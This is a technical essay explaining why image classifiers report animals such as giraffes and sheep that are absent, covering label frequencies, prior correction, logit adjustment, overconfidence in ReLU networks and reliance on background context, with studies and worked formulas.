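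Later work supports this. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) tested two CLIP models on groups of visual concepts, such as textures, and found that they generally scored higher on groups mentioned more often in the training captions. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that two vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, did better on emotions whose names are more common in print. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL. Because Google hasn't published Gemini's training data, the paper used word counts from Google Books as a stand-in for word frequencies in the training data.

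These results are about how well models recognise common and rare things, while the giraffe bias is about false reports. A model can be good at recognising giraffes without reporting them where there are none. Both of the later studies use the F1 score, which goes down when a model misses a label or reports it too often, so a label that served as the default guess for every unclear picture would score lower. The studies support the claim that training frequencies shape what models can do, but they don't show that common labels become default guesses.

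Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, come closer to the scene-level question by counting pairs of words. Their measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would by chance. Suppose "giraffe" and "savannah" each occur in one caption in 1,000. By chance, they would occur together in one caption in a million. If they occur together in one in 10,000, the ratio is 100, and the PMI, which is the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about 4.6. Dividing by the chance rate keeps word pairs from scoring high just because the words are common.

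Qu and Xie counted the pairs in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web pictures. They then used an image generator to make pictures of 200,000 pairs, ranging from common to bizarre, and asked a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to name one member of each pair. The model was right 14 percentage points more often for the 5 per cent of pictures with the highest PMI than for the 5 per cent with the lowest. It thus recognised the same object more easily when the object appeared with something it was often paired with in the training data. A larger model narrowed the gap only slightly. Some of the gap may have arisen because the generator drew unusual pairs badly, but the researchers also found a 10-point gap when they pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs.

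Training on pasted pictures reduced that gap to 1 point for other pasted pictures but made little difference for the generated ones. The model seems to have learned to handle pasting more than unusual surroundings in general.

Qu and Xie also tested LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that uses CLIP to process images, on yes-or-no questions. It answered "yes" more often when the things in the question often appear together in captions, and they conclude that it does so regardless of what the picture shows. That would be very close to a giraffe bias, but the correlation they report is for questions whose correct answer was "yes", where a model that is better at recognising familiar combinations would produce the same pattern. A better test would be how often it answers "yes" when something usually found in the scene is missing, as when someone asks about a giraffe in an empty savannah.

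Larger collections may not supply the missing empty scenes either. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines what people leave out of web captions. In LAION, it finds the word "black" in 3.2 per cent of captions, but words that indicate the order of events in only about 0.2 per cent. Colours are also easier to learn because black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". The absence of animals is probably more like the order of events, since captions rarely mention it and an empty field looks little like an empty kitchen.

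### When a skewed training set is right

Thomas Lumley, a statistician, objected to the idea that training data should contain every label equally often in *How many giraffes?*, his December 2019 review of Shane's book. One of Shane's examples is a program that rates random sandwich recipes. Nearly all random sandwiches are awful, so the program gets the lowest error rate by calling them all awful. Shane suggests training it on equal numbers of good and bad sandwiches, or penalizing it more for missing a good one.

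Lumley objects that balancing the training data treats imbalance as a bug "when it's often a feature". Random recipes really do produce awful sandwiches almost every time, and a program trained on equal numbers of good and bad recipes will make more mistakes on real recipes. He sees the same problem in medical research. Researchers often first try a screening test on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, where it does well. When they then try it on the general population, where the disease is rare, most of the positive results can be false.

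The 9 to 1 ratio in the giraffe example would be fine for a program that sorts photographs from a reserve where nine pictures in ten contain a giraffe. The answer of 0.75 would be correct, and training on equal numbers of photographs with and without giraffes would make the program worse. The same program gives absurd answers about hillsides in Ireland. The fault lies in the mismatch between where the training photographs came from and where people use the program.

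Lumley's argument is compatible with a training set that doesn't match real-world frequencies. If one scene in 1,000 contains a giraffe, a representative set of 10,000 photographs would include about ten giraffe scenes, too few to learn from. A developer could reasonably collect hundreds of giraffe photographs so that the program learns what giraffes look like, and then correct for the excess.

### Correcting the priors

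The correction is simple and needs no retraining if the real frequencies are known. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) multiply each label's probability by its real frequency divided by its frequency in the training set, then rescale the results to add up to one. In the example, "giraffe" gets 0.75 × 0.001/0.9, or about 0.0008, and "no animal" gets 0.25 × 0.999/0.1, or about 2.5. Rescaling gives the correct probability of a giraffe, about 0.03 per cent.

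Usually nobody knows the real frequencies, so Saerens and colleagues estimate them from the new pictures. Their procedure starts with the training frequencies as its estimate and uses them to correct the model's output for every new picture. It then averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate of how common each label is, corrects the original outputs again with that estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This is an instance of expectation-maximisation, a general statistical method.

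Saerens and colleagues tested the correction for changed class frequencies on three sets of medical records. The networks trained on equal numbers of two diagnoses, then classified cases in which one diagnosis made up only 20 per cent. The correction raised accuracy from 67.4 to 76.3 per cent for diabetes and from 68.0 to 75.7 for liver disorders, but only from 91.3 to 92.0 for breast cancer, where there was less room for improvement. With the true frequencies, accuracy would have been 78.3, 79.1 and 92.6 per cent. In a separate test on artificial data, correcting when the frequencies hadn't changed lowered accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point. To avoid this, they recommend first testing statistically whether the frequencies have changed.

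The procedure needs a fairly large batch of pictures from the place of use. A tourist's single photograph isn't enough, and a general service like Azure receives pictures from thousands of places at once. Rare labels are also harder to estimate than the labels in the published tests. The rarest label that Saerens and colleagues tried made up 10 per cent of the cases, and the procedure estimated it at 14.7 per cent. An error of that size would be 47 times a true frequency of 0.1 per cent.

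The formula allows the proportions of the labels to change, but it also assumes that pictures with a given label look the same as before, which is harder to meet for scenes like Shane's. COCO's photographs without a giraffe are mostly of people, streets and rooms, whereas the pictures Azure mislabelled were of hillsides. If a developer used the overall frequencies, with giraffes going from 2.2 per cent of the training photographs to 0.1 per cent in the real world, the formula would lower the invented 0.75 only to 0.12. That would change the top answer, but 0.12 is still hundreds of times too high, because the imbalance within this type of scene was much greater than the overall one.

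Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, correct the logits for a different purpose. From each label's logit, they subtract the natural logarithm of its training prior πᵢ, multiplied by a number τ that a developer can tune:

adjusted zᵢ = zᵢ − τ ln πᵢ

Setting τ to 1 removes the prior term from Bayes' rule and leaves only the evidence. In the giraffe example, the evidence favors "no animal" by 3 to 1, so the adjusted probability of a giraffe is 0.25. This would be right if half of all such scenes had giraffes.

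The aim is to reduce the balanced error, the average of the error rates for each label. A program that always answered "no animal" would be wrong about only one real scene in 1,000, but its balanced error would be 50 per cent because it would miss every giraffe. On a version of the CIFAR-10 image collection whose most common label was 100 times as frequent as its rarest, the adjustment with τ equal to 1 reduced the balanced error from 27.2 to 22.6 per cent. The best value of τ reduced it to 19.1 per cent. On iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal pictures, the balanced error fell from 38.7 to 34.0 per cent with τ equal to 1. Menon and colleagues did slightly better on both collections, with the same value of τ, by building the adjustment into the loss during training.

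Tuning matters because the formula assumes the model's probabilities are accurate, and neural networks' probabilities often aren't. The adjustment also assumes that pictures with a given label look the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that this assumption is hard to satisfy for rare labels, since a few examples can't show all the ways a thing may look. A lower balanced error can also mean more mistakes overall, which was Lumley's objection.

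Logit adjustment, a standard remedy for skewed data, favours rare labels, and giraffe is one of the rarer labels in COCO as a whole. In a single-label classifier trained with COCO's overall proportions, the adjustment would multiply the odds of "giraffe" against "person" by about 25. A developer who believed the popular explanation and applied this remedy could therefore get more false giraffes. The adjustment would help only if the developer based it on label frequencies within each type of scene, which nobody has published for COCO.

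Re-weighting, an older approach, changes how much each photograph counts during training, typically by dividing its loss by its label's prior. In the example, each empty photograph would count nine times as much as each giraffe photograph. Among photographs with the patch, the 30 empty ones would then outweigh the 90 with giraffes by 3 to 1, and the network would learn a giraffe probability of 0.25, the same as with logit adjustment.

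But weighting the loss works only if the network can't tell the photographs apart. A large network can often fit every training photograph almost perfectly, for instance by picking up on accidental details, and then the loss on each one is close to zero. Multiplying such a small loss by nine still leaves it close to zero, so the weights have little effect. Menon and colleagues give this as a reason to shift the logits instead.

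Lumley accepts unequal weights if they reflect how much harm each mistake does. Missing a case of pancreatic cancer can be fatal, whereas a false alarm leads to a biopsy, so a screening test should favour detection, though not so strongly that it sends a tenth of the population for biopsies. A giraffe tagger should likewise report a giraffe only if the probability of one, multiplied by the harm of missing it, exceeds the probability of none, multiplied by the harm of a false report. With the uncorrected probability of 0.75, it would report a giraffe in the blotchy patch even if a false report were twice as bad as a miss. With the corrected probability of 0.03 per cent, it would do so only if a miss were at least about 3,000 times as bad as a false report.

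## Why does a classifier label an unfamiliar image with confidence?

The invented giraffe classifier in the earlier examples could answer "no animal", but most image classifiers have no label like that. Their label set is closed, meaning every answer must come from the designers' list, so a picture of anything else still gets a label from that list, sometimes with high confidence.

### A list without giraffes

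Throughout the 2010s, researchers usually trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 labels. The list in *imagenet class data*, on Hugging Face, includes 118 breeds of dog, along with zebra, hartebeest, impala, gazelle, llama and Arabian camel, but not giraffe. A classifier with these labels can never report a giraffe that isn't there, as Azure notoriously did, but it has to label every real giraffe as something else.

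No published output for a giraffe photograph was found, but one for an elephant gives an idea of what would happen. In *Image classification using deep learning*, a course notebook, the ImageNet classifier VGG16 assigns an elephant photograph a probability of 97.2 per cent for "African elephant", 2.3 per cent for "tusker" and 0.4 per cent for "Indian elephant". The other 997 labels share about 0.013 per cent, most of it for "Arabian camel".

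Suppose that ImageNet had left out elephants as well as giraffes. Deleting the three elephant labels and rescaling the remaining probabilities, which is equivalent to applying softmax to the remaining logits, raises the probability of "Arabian camel" from one in 10,000 to 78 per cent. The camel's logit and the features the network computed from the picture haven't changed, but no remaining label fits better. A network trained without elephants would have learned somewhat different features, so the exact figure doesn't matter much.

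The list also determines which false reports are possible. ImageNet's labels include "alp" and "valley", so a classifier trained on it could label one of Shane's empty hillsides reasonably without reporting a sheep. They also include "comic book", which would have suited Seifert's copy of *Flash Comics*. The closest-sounding label for Shane's stick on the ground is "walking stick", which in ImageNet means the insect.

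A classifier can also wrongly label an image "giraffe" when the correct label is available. *Towards Automatic Wild Animal Monitoring* (2016) tested networks with 26 labels on pictures from camera traps, which are cameras triggered by passing animals. The best accuracy was 88.9 per cent, and one of the mistakes shown in the paper is a Grant's gazelle labelled as a giraffe. Gazelles were presumably among the 26 labels, and the picture was of the same kind as the training pictures, so this was an ordinary confusion between two animals. A single example can't show whether giraffe was a more common wrong answer than zebra.

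### Confidence and the size of the logits

A classifier with a closed label set has to output one of its labels, but it doesn't have to give that label a high probability. With 1,000 labels, it could give each one a probability of 0.1 per cent. The probabilities depend on the size of the logits as well as their order.

In the earlier three-label example, logits of 2.0 for giraffe, 0.5 for horse and 0.1 for bicycle gave giraffe a probability of 0.73. Tripling the logits to 6.0, 1.5 and 0.3 raises that probability to 0.99, and halving the original logits lowers it to 0.54. Neither change reorders the labels or adds evidence about what the picture shows.

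Training tends to make the logits large. If the photograph shows a giraffe, tripling the logits cuts the loss from 0.32 to about 0.01. Once a network ranks the correct label first for nearly all its training photographs, spreading the logits further apart keeps lowering the average loss, which never quite reaches zero. Developers commonly limit this growth with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is known to reduce overconfidence. But the penalty doesn't depend on how familiar a picture is, so it doesn't specifically make the logits smaller for a stick than for a giraffe.

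### Scaling an image without limit

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large family of networks, multiplying all the pixel values of almost any image by a large enough number brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 1, or certainty.

The family consists of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. Between the ReLUs, the network only multiplies by weights, sums the results and adds constants called biases. The proof also covers some common variations, such as layers that take the average or maximum of neighbouring numbers.

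The first step is to see that such a network is a patchwork of simple formulas. Suppose someone changes an image so slightly that no ReLU's input switches between positive and negative. Each ReLU then either passes its number on or outputs zero, just as before, and the whole network reduces to multiplication and addition. If x is the list of pixel values, the logits are

f(x) = Vx + a

where V is a table of weights with one row for each label, and a is a list of constants, also one for each label. A different pattern of active ReLUs gives a different V and a. The images that share a formula form a region with flat sides, and because the network has a finite number of ReLUs, there is a finite number of regions.

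The second step is to multiply the image by a number α and let α grow. The scaled images lie on a straight line that starts at the all-zero image and runs outward forever. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves it can't come back. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.

From that point on, a single formula applies, and the logit of label i is α(vᵢ·x) + aᵢ, where vᵢ is the label's row in V and vᵢ·x is the sum of the pixel values multiplied by the weights in that row. If k is the label with the largest vₖ·x, its probability is

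pₖ = 1 / (1 + Σᵢ exp(−α(vₖ·x − vᵢ·x) + aᵢ − aₖ))

where the sum runs over all the other labels. Each difference vₖ·x − vᵢ·x is positive, so every exponential shrinks towards zero as α grows, and pₖ tends to 1. This is the tripling example continued without end.

The proof requires that no two rows of V are identical in the region where the line ends up, because two labels with the same row would share the probability no matter how large α became. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine identical rows in a normally trained network. The words "almost any image" exclude exact ties between the top two labels.

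The constants in a make no difference in the limit, so if a network stores the label frequencies of its training data there, they do not affect which label wins once α is large enough. The label whose weights best match the pattern in the image wins, even if the match is poor and the label is rare. The theorem therefore explains confident wrong answers, but not a bias towards a frequent label.

Softmax alone doesn't force this result. Hein and colleagues also analyse an older design, the radial basis function network. Each of its logits is a sum of terms, and each term fades towards zero as the input gets farther from one training example. Far from all the training examples, every logit is close to zero, so softmax gives each of K labels a probability close to 1/K. The network still outputs a label, but its confidence is close to the lowest possible.

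Dividing all the logits by a fixed number before applying softmax, a common remedy for overconfidence, doesn't help here because a larger α cancels out the division. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra label and proves that, in a ReLU network, the probability of this label comes to dominate those of the original labels as an image moves away from the training data. The original labels' logits grow at most in proportion to α, so an extra logit that grows faster eventually overtakes them.

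### Confident answers to meaningless pictures

The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum. If pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), multiplying a photograph's pixel values by 1,000 doesn't produce a valid image. The theorem's relevance to photographs depends on whether confidence gets very high before the pixels reach their limit.

Hein and colleagues tested this on networks trained on handwritten digits, house numbers, and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They generated 10,000 images of random noise and scaled each one up until the network's confidence reached 99.9 per cent. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for the digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for the house numbers. When they also trained networks to spread their probability evenly on noise images, scaling still produced 99.9 per cent confidence,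 but the median factor for CIFAR-10 rose to 45.

Most of the scaled images weren't valid, so Hein and colleagues set every value above the maximum back to the maximum. At a scaling factor of 8.1, this affects about 88 per cent of the values and leaves a mostly white picture with coloured specks. The normally trained networks still classified more than 98 per cent of these pictures with confidence above 95 per cent. The limit on pixel values therefore rules out the theorem's extreme case but doesn't prevent very confident answers.

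Networks can also be confident about unfamiliar images that haven't been scaled. In another test, the researchers started with smoothed noise and searched nearby for the image that gave the highest confidence, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3. For all four normally trained networks, the average confidence on the resulting images rounded to 1.000. The images they printed don't look like digits, animals or vehicles.

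A well-known earlier study, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), searched for images that would get high scores from networks trained on ImageNet or on handwritten digits. It used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of images and keeps those that the classifier scores highest, and gradient ascent, which calculates how to change the pixels to raise a chosen label's score. Both methods produced pictures that people couldn't recognise at all but that the networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99 per cent confidence. In one case, a network gave the label "lion" to what looked like television static.

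These searches prove that such images exist, but they are weak evidence of how often people would come across one. Someone who tries thousands of variations and keeps those the network labels most confidently will find extreme cases even if they are very rare among ordinary pictures. Shane gave Visual Chatbot a photograph of a stick that nobody had adjusted to make the program report a bird. To learn how a network treats pictures like that, researchers have to test it on unfamiliar images chosen without first checking its output.

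### Ordinary unfamiliar pictures

Hein and colleagues also ran such tests, using a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with ten labels for animals and vehicles. It correctly labelled about 91 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs. The researchers then measured its average confidence on other images.

| Images given to the CIFAR-10 network | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.95 |
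| Smoothed random noise | 0.83 |
| House numbers | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.76 |
| ImageNet photographs, without similar categories | 0.76 |
| Classrooms | 0.74 |

None of the ten labels is right for a classroom or a house number, and an even spread over the labels would give a confidence of 0.10, so the network was far too confident. It was still clearly less confident on every set of unfamiliar images than on its test photographs, so unfamiliarity had some effect.

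An average confidence of 0.76 is possible only if more than half of the images get a confidence above 0.5, so a handful of unusual images can't account for these results. The average can still hide a lot of variation between images.

Confidence also did not fall steadily as the images became stranger. This network was more confident about noise than about pictures of classrooms, even though noise looks less like a photograph. By contrast, noise got the lowest average confidence of all the ordinary test sets from the networks trained on digits (0.46) and house numbers (0.72). A network's response to an unfamiliar image evidently depends on which features the image activates as well as on how unusual it is.

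### Drifting towards the label frequencies

Kang and colleagues hypothesized that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs move towards the optimal constant solution, the best single prediction for a model that ignores its input. This challenged the common view that networks are generally erratic and overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

Networks were trained on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, and tested on less familiar versions of the same material. In one test, CIFAR-10 photographs were corrupted by increasing amounts. A network trained on photographs from 200 ImageNet categories had to label sketches and other artistic renditions, and one trained on product photographs had to label clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object. Other tests used new subtypes of the same categories, skin images from patients in another country, or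 images with blurred faces.

Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to tell its images from the training images. The set's score was the average probability that this classifier gave to "test set" when shown a test image. A score of 0.5 means the classifier couldn't tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it always could.

For networks trained with cross-entropy, they measured the distance from the constant solution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two lists of probabilities. If pᵢ is the network's probability for label i and fᵢ is the label's frequency in the training data, the distance is

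D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / fᵢ)

D is zero when the network's output equals the label frequencies and grows as the output becomes more one-sided. In the three-label example, with equally common labels, probabilities of 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11 give a D of 0.33. Tripling the logits increases D to 1.02, close to the maximum of 1.10 for complete certainty.

Averaged over each test set and five training runs, the distance fell as the unfamiliarity score rose. This held for images and text, several network designs and three kinds of loss. With one kind of loss, networks had to estimate both a quantity, such as a person's age, and how uncertain the estimate was. The estimated uncertainty rose for unfamiliar inputs, as the constant solution predicts. It would have fallen if the networks had simply produced smaller numbers for those inputs, so the result helps rule out that simpler explanation.

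A network that drifts towards the label frequencies develops a default label only if the training labels are skewed, as they are in COCO. In CIFAR-10, all ten labels are equally common, so the constant solution gives each a probability of 10 per cent. A network that drifts towards it becomes less confident and has no default label.

The experiments don't cover objects missing from the label set, such as a giraffe given to an ImageNet classifier, because nearly everything in the test sets belonged to a category the network had learned. The distance measure is informative only if the test sets have about the same mix of labels. The unfamiliarity score can also mislead, because a test set containing only sheep would be easy to tell apart from a mixed training set, even though a network that had learned to recognise sheep would have no trouble with it. For the product reviews, Kang and colleagues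 kept only test reviews that the network had classified wrongly, to enlarge the shift. Wrong answers are usually less confident than right ones, so that selection could have produced some of the trend by itself.

### Why the features shrink

Kang and colleagues explain the drift by how each layer processes its input. A layer multiplies its incoming features by weights and then adds its biases. Training tunes the weights to the combinations of features in the training images, which are only a small part of all possible combinations. An unfamiliar image tends to produce combinations that fit the weights badly, so the products are small. The next layer receives a weaker signal, which may also fit its weights badly, and the signal fades further with each layer. The biases don't fade because they don't depend on the image, so they increasingly determine the output.

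They checked each part of this on small networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the products of features and weights in the later layers became smaller relative to those for training images, and a smaller share of the features lay in the directions the weights respond to most strongly. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the networks' output was close to the constant solution. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same trends on sketches and artistic renditions.

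It isn't obvious why the biases should match the label frequencies. Kang and colleagues analysed a simplified network with two labels, whose only bias is in the last layer, and proved that training makes this bias proportional to the balance of labels among the training images closest to being misclassified. If 60 of 100 such images have one label and 40 have the other, the bias favours the first. The bias matches the overall label frequencies only if these difficult images have the same mix of labels as the rest. Giraffes are distinctive, so photographs of them may be underrepresented among the difficult images. The bias would then favour giraffes less than their number in the training data suggests.

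Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. In one, they altered handwritten digits slightly in the direction that most increased the network's loss. The simple classifier could tell these digits from the training images, yet the network's outputs moved away from the constant solution and its features became larger. Such changes probably push an image into the combinations that the weights respond to.

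The second exception is more relevant to giraffes because nobody designed the images to fool the network. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces drifted towards the constant solution when the photographs were blurred. But when Kang and colleagues added impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over a picture, the features grew and the estimated ages rose. They suspect that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles, so the noise, though unfamiliar as a whole, resembled something it had learned to detect.

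### Large features and small ones

These results are consistent because a logit has a part that depends on the image and a bias that doesn't. In an invented example, a classifier's training photographs are 30 per cent giraffes, 50 per cent horses and 20 per cent bicycles, and its biases reproduce those frequencies exactly. A clear picture of a giraffe adds 4 to the giraffe logit, 1 to the horse logit and nothing to the bicycle logit. The table shows the effect of scaling these contributions up or down in proportion.

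| Strength of the image's contribution | Giraffe | Horse | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| One tenth | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Normal | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Double | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |

Hein and colleagues scaled up an image's pixels, which eventually makes the contributions grow without limit. The unfamiliar images that Kang and colleagues used mostly made the contributions smaller. Both results can hold for the same network because scaling an image strengthens its pattern without changing it, whereas a sketch of a dog has a different pattern from a photograph. The theorem from Hein and colleagues should apply to most of the image classifiers that Kang and colleagues trained, since these were built from ReLUs.

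Another difference is that Kang and colleagues report averages over whole test sets, while the giraffe stories are about individual images. An average can move towards the label frequencies while some images still get confident labels. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on classrooms was well below its average on its own test photographs but still very high.

Shane's pictures of hillsides, rocks and sticks were ordinary photographs, so the limitless scaling in the theorem has little bearing on them. A full drift towards the overall label frequencies doesn't explain the giraffes either, because giraffe is too rare a label. A partial drift might, if the image still produced a strong signal for trees and grass but only a weak one for anything that would show whether an animal was there. The output could then approach the label frequencies for that type of scene, as in the earlier 9 to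 1 example. Kang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Another explanation is a partial match, as with the noise that made faces look older. If a tree trunk in broken shade activates features that the network learned from giraffes' necks and coats, the giraffe logit can be high by itself, even in a tagger. This can happen even if giraffe isn't a common label. Testing it would mean looking inside the network at the features behind each false giraffe, which nobody outside Microsoft can do for the Azure service Shane used.

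## Does a classifier recognise the animal or its usual surroundings?

Shane wrote on AI Weirdness in 2018 that Azure reported sheep every time she gave it a certain kind of green, treeless landscape, but mislabelled real sheep in unusual places. It labelled sheep indoors as cats, and sheep in someone's arms or on a leash as dogs. It could label sheep in water as birds or polar bears, and it labelled sheep painted orange as flowers. It labelled goats that climbed trees as birds, or possibly giraffes.

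Like the giraffe stories, these are anecdotes. They also don't all describe the same system, because many come from a Twitter thread for which Shane mostly used another program, NeuralTalk2. But they suggest a simple test of whether the label changes when the same animal appears in different surroundings. Researchers published several such tests between 2018 and 2020.

### Why grass can stand in for a sheep

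Grass is a context cue, a feature of the surroundings that predicts a label without being the labelled object. Training treats context cues and features of the animal alike. When it corrects a label's logit, it changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature in that photograph:

change in wᵢⱼ ∝ (yᵢ − pᵢ) × hⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects feature j to label i, hⱼ is the strength of the feature, and yᵢ − pᵢ is the label's target minus its predicted probability. Suppose a training photograph labelled "sheep" shows a distant flock on a hillside, and the grass feature has a strength of 1.0 while the wool feature has a strength of 0.1. Whatever probability the network gives "sheep", the weight from grass to "sheep" rises ten times as much as the weight from wool.

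Close-ups of sheep strengthen the weight from wool. But once grass and wool together bring the probability close to 1, yᵢ − pᵢ is close to zero, so further training does little to reduce the network's reliance on grass. Researchers call this shortcut learning: the network relies on a pattern that works on the training data but fails when the animal and its usual surroundings don't appear together.

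Training photographs of grass without sheep reduce the weight linking grass to "sheep". If they show cows or horses, they also strengthen the link from grass to "cow" or "horse", so the classifier comes to associate grass with grazing animals in general. Photographs of picnics or parked cars on grass weaken that association, but photographs of empty fields, which are rare in COCO, would correct it most clearly.

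### The same animals at new cameras

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels that a commercial service, Clarifai, gave to three photographs of cows. Clarifai labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one beach photograph, the top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for the other, the most specific animal label was "mammal".

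Their main experiment relied on camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph the same background repeatedly, with no photographer choosing what to frame. The researchers used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal. They trained a network on pictures from ten of the cameras, then tested it on pictures taken by the same cameras on other days and by nine cameras not used in training.

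The network mislabelled 19 per cent of the animals at the familiar cameras and 41 per cent at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar at both, so a change in the class priors probably doesn't explain the difference. But each camera had its own mix, so a network could learn to associate a particular clearing with a particular animal.

Cropping the pictures to a box around the animal removed most of the surroundings and lowered the error rates to 8 per cent at the familiar cameras and 20 per cent at the new ones. Since a gap remained, background scenery can't be the whole explanation. The crops still differed in lighting and type of camera, and they included some of the ground around the animal.

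Training on all the available pictures from the ten cameras instead of half of them raised accuracy on crops from new cameras only from 83.0 to 83.4 per cent. Adding a label for empty scenes didn't make the network better at recognising animals in new places either. When Beery and colleagues trained a version on whole pictures, including empty frames, with "empty" as a sixteenth label, its error rates were 21 and 41 per cent, about the same as before.

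Detectors, which draw a box around each object, did better, with average precision falling from about 77 to 71 at new cameras. The pictures remain a standard test, and *WildIng* (2026) combines them with pictures from the Serengeti to test how wildlife models perform when the region changes.

### Swapping the background

A new camera changes many things at once, so Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues isolated the background in *Noise or Signal* (2020) by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other photographs. They sorted the photographs into nine broad categories, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. Networks trained only on backgrounds labelled 40 to 50 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with the 11 per cent expected from random guessing.

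The most informative comparison is between two sets of pictures in which objects were pasted onto new backgrounds. One set used backgrounds from the object's own category, such as a bird on the background from another bird photograph, and the other used backgrounds from a random category. Both sets have rough cut edges, so the difference in accuracy comes from the background. Accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on the random backgrounds for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points lower for those trained only on the nine categories.

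Xiao and colleagues also found that for 87.5 per cent of the objects, they could choose a background that made the network output the background's category. This is a worst case, since one such background is enough for an object to count. In unaltered photographs, the background misled the network only about 3 per cent of the time. The network seemed to classify about 35 per cent of the photographs correctly only because of the background.

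The main argument for context cues is that the background in ordinary photographs is real evidence, and it helped this network roughly ten times as often as it hurt. The 35 per cent figure is probably too high, because the researchers counted every photograph that the network classified correctly at first but got wrong once the object was on a random background. Some of those failures could come from objects that were cut out badly or from misleading new backgrounds.

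### Newer networks

Classifiers still depended on backgrounds in 2026. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 networks, including several versions of CLIP and vision transformers, a newer design that splits a picture into square patches and combines the features of all the patches. When the objects were erased and the gaps filled in, six representative networks still chose the correct label from ImageNet's 1,000 for an average of 13.3 per cent of the backgrounds, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Putting the objects on plain backgrounds lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points.

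They also varied how badly an object and its background matched. To measure this, they compared the lists of weights that networks use for two labels. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the lists for labels i and j, the distance is

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

which is zero when the lists point in the same direction. The researchers averaged this distance, after rescaling, over ten networks. As they moved from the closest backgrounds to the most distant, accuracy fell steadily, by 9 to 19 points in total. Distances based on a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings didn't produce the same steady decline, so the result concerns visual likeness as networks represent it.

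Nature scenes caused most of the drop in accuracy. With some backgrounds, more often scenes of human life than of nature, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew. Bersch and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that nature scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations, which would fit Shane's hillsides.

In one vision transformer, each image patch was checked to see which label it pointed to. Sometimes the network's final answer was wrong even though many patches pointed to the correct object. In 98.7 per cent of these cases, the correct label was among the network's top five. A rule that used the positions of the patches to choose between the top two labels corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct answers wrong. So the network sometimes detects the animal and still labels the picture wrongly. But most of the accuracy lost on more unusual backgrounds came from pictures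 in which few patches pointed to the object.

Training on web-scale data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on birds pasted onto land or water and found that it classified 88.3 per cent of waterbirds correctly on water but only 70.1 per cent on land. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was less prone to misleading visual associations than simpler classifiers, and that larger versions of CLIP did better than smaller ones.

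There is evidence from unedited photographs too. *SwordBench* (2026) describes photographs of 45 animals in usual and unusual places, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP did significantly worse in the unusual places, though the two sets of photographs may also differ in other ways, such as the animal's pose. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) grouped CLIP's answers by background and found that CLIP strongly favoured "locomotive" or "bullet train" when the background contained railway tracks, even when the labelled object was something else.

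Vision-language models show a similar weakness when a question names something that would fit the scene. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) took 50 yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs and changed the object named in each question to one for which the scene was misleading. For a rural scene with a cow, "truck" became "sheep", which was also absent but more plausible. The F1 scores of GPT-5 and three smaller models fell from 96–100 to about 60. Random guessing would score about 50.

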